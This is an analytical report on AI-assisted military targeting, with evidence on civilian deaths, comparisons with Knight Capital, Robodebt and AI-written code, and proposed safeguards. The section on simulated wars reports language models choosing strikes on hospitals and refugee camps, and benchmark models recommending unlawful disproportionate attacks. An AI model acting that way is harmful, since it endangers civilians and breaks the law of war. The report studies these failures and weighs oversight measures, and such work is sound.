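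Imperfect targeting software could still save lives, because people also make deadly mistakes. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes the 2015 US attack on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 patients and staff, and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the blogger benvanroo compares AI targeting to self-driving cars, which get blamed for crashes that human drivers cause. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because researchers can count crashes per mile for both kinds of driver, while nobody outside the military can do the equivalent for air strikes.

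### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The Intercept published the article with Airwars, which titled its own version *Maven's dawn*. The figures below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

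| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the additional strikes, and about 19 came from more deaths per strike.

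The higher toll per strike is weak evidence of a real change. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine, and slightly more than one in five of the 153 later strikes is about 32. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in four. The death counts are even weaker evidence, because one additional strike that killed 20 people in the first period would have raised that period's rate to 0.69 deaths per strike, well above the later rate.

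The totals also depend on who is counting. In early 2020, the US military's Africa Command (AFRICOM) maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child near El Buur on 1 April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). AFRICOM's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 that alleged at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. Airwars counts deaths reported by local sources, so it includes cases the military never acknowledges. Those counts can also change when researchers search more thoroughly. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the way researchers collected reports may have changed during the second period.

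Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion but don't show that Maven increased harm. Bot Mutiny reports that the article also names other causes and describes AI's role as nearly impossible to establish. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the summary gives no figures from the company. The article includes no Pentagon response.

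### Software or looser rules?

Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules should lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, and the table shows both.

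Later years help separate the two causes a little. In 2025 the second Trump administration again lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared war zones, and US forces carried out a record 124 in Somalia. That was more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined, according to a count by New America, a US think tank, cited in DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Biden's four years must therefore have averaged fewer than 31 strikes a year, compared with about 76 a year in the two years after Maven's arrival. These figures come from two organisations' counts, but the difference is large. Maven already existed when Biden took office, so if the software had been the main cause of the bombing, strikes would probably not have fallen so far and then jumped when the rules changed.

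It doesn't cover deaths per strike, which are getting harder to study. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

Another reason to doubt that Maven drove the increase is that the early software only marked objects in drone video, and analysts in Somalia reportedly soon abandoned it. According to Lawfare, early users usually saw its detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone footage, and the Maven Smart System came later. Manson's book puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent, though Shabibi does not say those figures apply to Somalia. The early software did not write target lists or estimate casualties, so the Somalia figures are a poor guide to the effects of today's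 system, good or bad.

Even a correct detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. Without Maven, the helicopter crews might never have noticed the vehicle, and by Barakat's account the people in it were no threat.

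### A death in Iraq, and no record of the software

On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer at CENTCOM, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to find possible threats, and linked its use to those strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls this the first public statement of its kind about individual US strikes.

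One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military acknowledged a civilian death in a mid-2025 review, and Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi. His family had already received a letter of condolence, dated 29 January 2025, which did not explain the circumstances. The official count is not entirely settled, because a US report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

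When Airwars asked about AI, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication" that it was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements can be true if the investigators never looked for AI or had no records to consult, but then the first is very weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

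Even a record of AI use would not prove that software caused the death. Al-Rawi was a bystander, so the program could have identified the car correctly while the crew overlooked the man beside it or the casualty estimate left him out. An investigator would need to know which program contributed to which step, what it produced, how many casualties staff expected, and how many people died.

Without that information, researchers cannot sort strikes into those that used AI and those that did not. Guessing makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose civilians are harmed in 10 percent of 500 strikes that use the software and 20 percent of 500 strikes that do not. If a researcher puts 30 percent of each group in the wrong category, the measured rates are 13 and 17 percent. The software has halved the rate of harm, but it appears to have cut it by less than a quarter. If half of each group is in the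 wrong category, both measured rates are 15 percent.

Selective disclosure can bias a study's result in either direction. The software will look safe if the study uses strikes that officials praise as AI successes, and dangerous if it uses strikes where journalists suspected AI after a disaster.

Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported nearly all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If so, even complete records would include few strikes planned without Maven for comparison, and those would probably differ in other ways. Researchers would instead have to compare different versions of the software, or units that used it differently under the same rules.

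Keeping such records looks feasible. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, has created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. If staff had copied that notice into the target folder, CENTCOM could have answered the question about al-Rawi's death.

### Language models in simulated wars

Because field data are scarce, researchers have tested language models in invented conflicts. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 30 simulations with each of three general-purpose models. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns. Every turn, it chose three actions for each country from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, strikes on military sites, and strikes on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

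In Drinkall's simulations, Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7 percent of runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 percent. Each run allowed up to 252 choices, with six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian strike only 3.47 times per run on average, or about 1.4 percent of that maximum. That is still alarming, because a commander should never order an attack on a working hospital. The models also chose strikes with higher assumed death tolls as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a toll based on past attacks, and the average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

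The experiment is weak evidence about fielded systems, as Drinkall largely acknowledges. The models played governments rather than targeting staff, and half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. No human players faced the same choices, so the results cannot show whether people would have done better. A fielded system also combines databases, image recognition and human review, and its language model may have had special training. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told PBS that older military AI was built for one task and trained on specific data, unlike the language models now used in decision support. A test of chatbots therefore does not measure how well the early Maven recognised objects such as trucks.

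Drinkall's list always labels a hospital as a hospital. The military record at Minab described a school as part of a naval base, so it would not have triggered a refusal even from a model that refuses every strike on a school.

Newer models, at least the large ones, do better on a harder test. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Each scenario included a legal difficulty, such as human shields or a military site next to a protected one.

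| Models | Recommendations that complied with the law |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0–38.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 percent. Models that identified the legal problem usually complied with the law, so most failures came from not identifying it. Compressing the small models to save memory made them much worse, and one model's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. Drones or field computers that cannot connect to a large model may have to rely on these compressed ones.

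These scores also need caution because three of the tested models graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, and may have passed answers that contained mistakes they make themselves. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed or falsified part of the information in each scenario, which is closer to the problem of old records. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of 519 questions based on US military rules, likewise found large differences among 21 models. A military could use such tests to reject a bad model, but they cannot measure how many civilians a good one would save.

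### Harm per strike and total harm

The two sides of the debate often measure different things. Supporters usually talk about precision, which concerns the harm from each strike, while critics point to the total number of dead. The two figures can move in opposite directions because:

total deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a week and kills an average of 0.5 civilians per strike, or 50 a week. It then buys software that cuts the average to 0.3 and finds enough targets for 400 strikes a week. Each strike now kills 40 percent fewer civilians on average, but weekly civilian deaths rise to 120.

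| Fall in deaths per strike | Growth in strikes that cancels it out |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as many |
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

In Somalia the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep the total at 25. The Israeli military's own figures imply that it attacked about three times as many targets a day in the first 35 days of the Gaza war as in the 2021 war, so deaths per target would have had to fall by about two thirds to keep daily deaths level. Instead, the military raised its casualty limits, which makes it hard to isolate the software's part in the death toll. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that faster warfare brought faster civilian deaths, though it does not treat AI as the only cause. That argument is compatible with the Israeli military's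 claim of greater precision.

The average number of civilian deaths per strike can fall without any strike becoming safer. If 100 strikes near homes kill 50 civilians, and software adds 100 strikes on remote depots that kill five, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.275, even though the strikes near homes are as deadly as before and total deaths have risen from 50 to 55. A fair comparison needs similar targets struck under similar rules.

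The average number of deaths per strike also obscures the rare strikes that kill many people. The US government has accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The prosecutor's count of 156 deaths at Minab adds only about 0.012 deaths per strike to an average over 13,500 strikes. Software could make thousands of routine strikes slightly safer and still barely change the total number of deaths if it failed to catch the few errors that kill dozens of people at once.

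More strikes can still mean fewer deaths if they end a war sooner. At 50 deaths a week, the air force in the example would kill 400 civilians in an eight-week war. At 120 a week, it would kill 240 if the faster campaign ended the war in two weeks, but 960 if the war still lasted eight. The case for speed therefore depends on whether the additional targets matter enough to shorten the war. According to the officers, many of the additional targets in Gaza were the homes of junior militants.

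## What do other fast automated decision systems show about oversight?

Civilian organisations also use software that makes decisions faster than people can check them. When those decisions go wrong, regulators, courts or researchers can often get the records, but outsiders rarely can after an air strike. Good records exist for a US stockbroker whose trading software ran out of control in 2012, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically from 2015, and a software company that told its engineers in 2025 to double their output with AI.

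These cases can be compared with targeting by asking how old or crude the input was, whether the checks were independent of one another, how much time was given to approval, and how soon someone who could act on errors learned of them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

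The losses came from a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program, which meant that Power Peg would never stop if it ran, and they did not retest it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

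Knight did not require a second person to check an installation, and nobody checked this one. It had several controls on orders before they reached the router but too few on the orders that left it. The SEC gave the example of comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Such a comparison would have shown about 19,000 trades for every customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router, much as the 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the official target database.

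From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived, though in hindsight they look like a clear warning.

Once trading began, senior staff could see large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing linked that limit to the flow of orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The feedback had alerted them to a problem within minutes but did not identify the fault.

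Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could make similar errors, and it still had no way to test whether they were relying on stale data. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

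### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australians on welfare had to report their earnings every fortnight, while employers reported annual totals to the tax office. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two figures and asked recipients to explain any difference. If a recipient did not reply or could not explain it, a program spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the official inquiry's description of this method.

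Suppose a student earns $13,000 in half a year of work, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports only that she earned the money during that tax year. The program spreads the $13,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which comes to $500 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (invented figures), it calculates an overpayment of $175 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. She receives a demand for $2,275, though she owes nothing.

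The annual total in this example is correct, but it cannot show what she earned in a given fortnight. The density tables in a casualty estimate have a similar weakness, since an average for apartment blocks cannot show who is in a particular block tonight. Robodebt's income data were also old. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the tax office transferred five years of records at once, so people had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt.

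Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year. They contacted recipients and could require records from employers. Under Robodebt, the department aimed to keep its staff out of the process wherever it could. It started with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and by late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian law journal LSJ. It was opening about as many cases in a week as it used to review in a year, although a notice only begins a review.

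The department knew early on that the method was inaccurate. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from manual calculations. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned the same year that averaging might not be lawful. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not respond, so averaging would have determined most of the debts. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department but did not send it.

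Officials later defended averaging as a last resort for people who had supplied no better evidence. The Royal Commission rejected this defence. It found that staff had rarely used averaging before 2015, and that when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement or other evidence that the average was realistic.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". But events in 2017 suggest that a human step alone may not be enough. In February, after heavy public criticism, the department restored a manual step before the program could calculate a debt from averages. Over the next three financial years, between 52 and 66 percent of debts still relied on averaging. A whistleblower had said in January that staff were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence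 already provided by the person or employer. Under that restriction, an officer can confirm that the program has divided by 26 correctly, but not that the debt exists.

The department measured success by completed reviews and money saved, which made the problem even harder to see. It reported that about 80 percent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent the error rate. Neither figure measured how many debts were correct, because the department counted a false debt as a successful review.

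Appeals did bring errors to the department's attention. From 2016 a tribunal set aside debts based on averages, and in March 2017 it ruled that an average was not enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averages in other cases. It stopped only in November 2019, after an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. This was five years after the internal analysis.

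### Twice as much code

Of the three cases, only the software company's did not begin with a known failure. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of finished changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the study does not name, reached its target after ten months. By then AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes.

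At most software companies, a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes into the product. In this case, the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
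| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The absolute numbers changed differently from the percentages. For every 100 changes before the order, there were about 310 afterwards. On that scale, changes with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful review than before. But changes that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment.

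The company kept up with the surge by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review, which did not get faster. Among changes that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge.

The expected damage did not appear. Engineers can reverse, or revert, a change that causes trouble. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, and developers who adopted AI did not have a higher share than before. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes soon after finishing them. Within a week, fixes followed AI-written changes more often than other changes, but so did new features, by almost the same margin, which suggests that the authors were busier rather than that the code was worse. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those written by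 AI were as likely as the others to get a human review, and took about 20 percent longer to pass it.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is the paper's interpretation, but weaker evidence that the missing reviews did not matter. Engineers revert a change only after somebody notices the fault, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. The study covers one company that was keen on AI and had many new projects. Much of the extra checking was also AI reviewing AI's work, so the author and reviewer of a change could fail for the same reason.

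Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that AI-assisted changes were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it seems to come from a few very prolific people. Among the heaviest users of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent, but it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before they had agents, so AI cannot explain all of their low rate.

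### The four answers compared

The last column of the table applies the same questions to the Minab strike, where the answers rest partly on unnamed officials.

| | Knight Capital | Robodebt | AI-written code | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Code unused for nine years | Annual totals treated as fortnightly pay | Newly written code | A military label at least ten years out of date |
| Independence of checks | No second check of the installation | Staff reportedly barred from using earlier evidence | Human review of a smaller share of changes, AI review of most | Reviewers relied on the same record |
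| Time for approval | None for each trade | Little or none at first | No shorter for careful reviews, which covered a smaller share of changes | Reportedly minutes |
| Feedback | Emails before trading, losses within minutes | Warnings from 2014, averaging stopped in 2019 | Reverts soon after release, other faults perhaps much later | News reports within hours, damage assessments within a week |

Lack of time does not explain all of these outcomes. Knight's staff had only minutes to act, but the officials behind Robodebt had more than four years and enough information to stop. Slowing a system down helps only if the people in charge want to be told when it is wrong. At the software company, people checked less and no measured harm followed, probably in part because the input was new and engineers could quickly undo a change that broke something.

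The clearest similarity between Knight, Robodebt and Minab is that all three relied on old or crude input. In each case somebody also had the correct information, but it did not affect the automated step. Three civilian cases cannot establish a general rule, though, and two of them are famous because they went badly. Many fast automated systems run for years without a disaster, and nobody writes official reports about them.

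### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few chances to pause or make substitutions. Coupling can also have a broader meaning, that an error passes from one step to the next. This can happen slowly, as it did through a chain of offices in Robodebt, and leave plenty of time to stop the error.

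Perrow's other condition was complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. He argued that where both conditions hold, serious accidents will happen sooner or later, and extra safety devices may add to the complexity. Operators also face conflicting demands, because complexity requires people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires immediate, rehearsed responses under central control.

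Knight Capital's failure closely fits Perrow's description. None of the unused code, the moved counter, the reused switch or the missed server did damage on its own. When they combined, the engineers had no rehearsed response, so they improvised and made the losses worse. Robodebt fits poorly, because its central flaw was simple and ministers could have stopped it in any week, but Perrow did not claim that every disaster fit his description.

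Minab lies somewhere between them. A wrong label on a building is a simple fault, but the date set for the attack and the long target list left the process with little slack.

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned Perrow's pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which had fewer serious accidents than his theory seemed to imply, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop it. Authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and crews rehearse constantly and report their own mistakes. If Knight had worked this way, someone would have had the job of reading those 97 emails and the authority to disconnect the router.

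The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near-accidents and concluded that Perrow's view explained them better, partly because organisations under political pressure hide their errors. Robodebt is evidence of this, since the Royal Commission found that officials had withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, and had misled him about it.

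Targeting staff would also find it hard to copy a carrier crew, which performs the same operation thousands of times and sees within seconds whether it worked. An analyst who prepares a target may never learn who was in the building, and officers in Gaza said the army had dropped damage assessments for junior targets. Giving a junior analyst the power to stop a strike would be useful only if that analyst could find out which earlier strikes had been mistakes.

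### What people can undo

People who receive a false debt know that something is wrong and can complain, which is how tribunals, journalists and welfare groups learned about Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that the rules and algorithms be made available to independent experts. A military cannot show its target list to the people on it, so a family in a wrongly labelled building cannot correct the record. Almost all corrections before a strike have to come from inside the military or from other governments and aid groups.

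Delay can also do more harm in war. A welfare department that waits a month to check a debt loses very little, but a commander who waits an hour to check a missile launcher may lose soldiers or civilians to the missile.

These systems differ most from automated targeting in how far their errors can be reversed. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, although it took a huge loss and other investors had already traded at distorted prices. The Australian government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion, but it could not undo all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

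An organisation that can undo its mistakes can check decisions less strictly beforehand. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and staff later find and fully reverse nine in ten of the errors, leaving five. If the decisions are strikes, nobody can reverse them, and reviewers would have to catch 45 of the 50 errors in advance to reach the same result. The software company can revert its bad changes, so its flat revert rate is a poor argument for reviewing strikes less.

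## Which safeguards can work at high speed, and what do they cost?

Nobody can reverse a strike, so a safeguard has to catch an error beforehand, or at least before the next strike repeats it. There is very little public evidence on how well the proposed safeguards work in war, so the calculations below use invented numbers.

### Expiry dates and warnings

An expiry date guards against stale data. The software blocks a target from going to approval if nobody has examined new evidence about the site within a fixed period, such as a year. If 2 percent of sites change use each year, about 20 in 1,000 records would be wrong after one year, compared with about 130 after seven years.

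A warning leaves the decision to the user, who can dismiss it with a click. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the data on Iran were old. According to the Turkish news site Harici, both the MIDB and its planned replacement, MARS, indicated that information needed updating before use. If most records carry such a notice, users can't tell from it which one describes a school.

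Blocking takes much more time. If 600 of 1,000 records have expired and a thorough check of each takes four hours, 25 analysts working 12-hour days would need eight days to clear them. Commanders who choose the date of an attack can start eight days earlier, but an enemy missile crew preparing to launch will not wait, so the rule needs an exception for urgent targets. That exception is also the easiest way to evade the rule, because hurried staff can call almost anything urgent. Abuse would be easier to spot if an officer had to sign each override and give a reason, and a superior saw the weekly count.

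Staff can also defeat the rule by renewing the date without checking the site, so the period should run from the newest photograph or report rather than from the last signature. An expiry date does not catch recent mistakes, such as the CIA's identification of the building in Belgrade, which was only weeks old and had been wrong from the start.

### Checking a different source

To avoid failing for the same reason as the first check, a second check could use this month's satellite photograph, a public map or a school's website. A program can compare every target on a list with these sources and pass the mismatches to a person.

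Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong. The program flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 correct ones, because public maps also contain errors. At four hours a target, 25 analysts can check the 135 flagged targets in less than two days, while checking the whole list would take them about 13 days. The drawback is that the program misses ten wrong targets, which may now get even less attention than before.

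Public sources are weakest where civilians leave few traces online, for example in a village without a mapped clinic or a warehouse that began sheltering families last week. An opponent could also label a headquarters as a school. A public listing should therefore be a reason to examine a site, but never enough to determine its status.

In 2023, CNA described a more direct source, a system that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, was then developing. Aid groups and others would report the locations of hospitals, water plants and relief operations in a standard format that military systems could import. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, would preserve each report. In most of the incidents CNA had studied, forces knew too little about the civilians around them, so the system would meet a real need. But the reports can still be out of date, and aid groups have to trust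 a military before they give it their coordinates. CNA acknowledged that this trust was often lacking.

### A cap tied to reviewers' hours

To keep approval from becoming a formality, a military could limit the number of approvals to the time its reviewers have:

maximum approvals per day = reviewer hours × 60 ÷ minimum minutes per target

Ten reviewers working 12 hours each and spending at least 20 minutes on each target could approve up to 360 targets a day. That is slightly more than the US daily average in Iran, so this limit would have held back few strikes over the whole campaign. On the first day, however, it would have postponed about 640 of the 1,000 targets.

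Those delays could weaken an attack, because the attacker has surprise on the first day, and launchers or commanders that survive it may disappear. But the last few hundred targets may not have been worth the hurry. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the attack began, Iran was still striking US forces in the region. That is a reason to ask what each additional target contributes, though it doesn't prove that a slower opening would have worked as well. A cap would make planners ask, because a weak target could take the place of a better one.

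Staff could get around a cap by adding reviewers in name only, leaving files open unread for 20 minutes, or listing ten buildings as one target.

### What a sample of 50 can show

When there is no time to check a whole list, staff can check a random part of it thoroughly. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and analysts examine a random 5 percent, or 50 targets. If they recognise every error they see, they will find 2.5 wrong entries on average, with an 83 percent chance of finding between one and four and a 7 percent chance of finding none. At four hours a target, the work takes 200 hours, or eight hours each for 25 analysts.

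Correcting the two or three wrong entries found in the sample leaves another 47 or 48 on the list, so the sample is useful mainly as a warning. It requires a rule, set in advance, for when to stop and check the rest.

| Hold the list if the sample contains | Chance of holding a list with 5% wrong | Chance of holding a list with 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 error | 93% | 40% |
| At least 2 errors | 73% | 9% |
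| At least 3 errors | 46% | 1% |

The strictest rule catches nearly all of the bad lists but also delays many better ones. That is probably the right way to err when decisions are irreversible, at least for fixed buildings that will still be there after the delay.

If analysts check 50 targets from a list of 1,000 and find no errors, the list could still contain as many as 56 wrong entries, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To be equally confident that fewer than 10 were wrong, they would need to check about 260 targets and find no errors. Even then, one of the 740 unchecked targets could be a school. A 5 percent sample has only a 5 percent chance of including any particular target, so it is unlikely to catch a single disastrous mistake.

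Three errors in the sample would suggest about 60 on the list, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to about 160. That would justify holding the list and looking for a pattern, such as whether all three came from the same database, but not correcting the three and releasing the other 950 targets with an estimated error rate of 6 percent. The Israeli army reportedly approved general use of Lavender's lists despite the errors in its sample.

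Analysts can find more errors if they concentrate on the riskiest records. If the 200 oldest entries contain 40 of the 50 errors, checking a random 50 of those entries will find ten errors on average. That sample doesn't measure the error rate among the other 800, so a careful staff would also check a small random sample of those. Sampling fails if planners keep adding targets after the check, or if the more thorough review uses the same database as the first one.

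### Testing reviewers and counting the dead

Checking a sample of entries tests the target list itself, and supervisors can also plant false entries to test the people who review it. Adding 20 false entries to 1,000 real ones would add less than seven hours of review in total, at 20 minutes each. The more serious drawback is the danger that the block on a planted target fails and a pilot receives the target. Reviewers can defeat the test if colleagues tip them off or the false entries share an obvious feature, such as a recent creation date. A supervisor who wants a good score can also plant easy mistakes.

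Neither test shows whether the casualty estimates are too low. To find out, staff have to save each estimate and compare it with the number of people who died in the strike. In the earlier example of a casualty limit, 100 of the 500 approved buildings held 30 people instead of the predicted 10. Someone who counted the dead after ten of those strikes would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one such building.

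Counting the dead takes drones, analysts and often weeks, because bodies lie under rubble and an opponent may inflate the toll. Staff may also be tempted to record every dead man as a fighter. A military can most easily prevent a comparison of estimated and actual deaths by not counting. The Intercept (2026) reported that on 14 May 2026 the top US commander in the war with Iran said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The same day, the Pentagon's inspector general noted in a report that the military had stopped funding a database that could have helped.

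The official totals also have gaps. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the figure of 153 excludes deaths from attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) gives the same number for the 2025 campaign in Yemen alone. If both reports are right, the Pentagon acknowledged no civilian deaths from more than 120 strikes in Somalia that year. Testing the casualty estimates against those totals would probably make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

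### Automatic pauses

US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broad index of share prices, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. Because the threshold is set in advance, nobody has to decide during a crash whether to stop trading, and traders get time to find out what is happening. A similar rule for air strikes would give commanders time to learn of a mistake before ordering more strikes.

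Hudson proposes such a rule for the United States. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a suspension of the relevant software in comparable missions. During the suspension, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the military would explain publicly what part the software had played. The proposal is modelled on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once a service has failed more often than agreed. The Red Cross recommends a milder rule, under which militaries would retest or suspend an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or lawful use.

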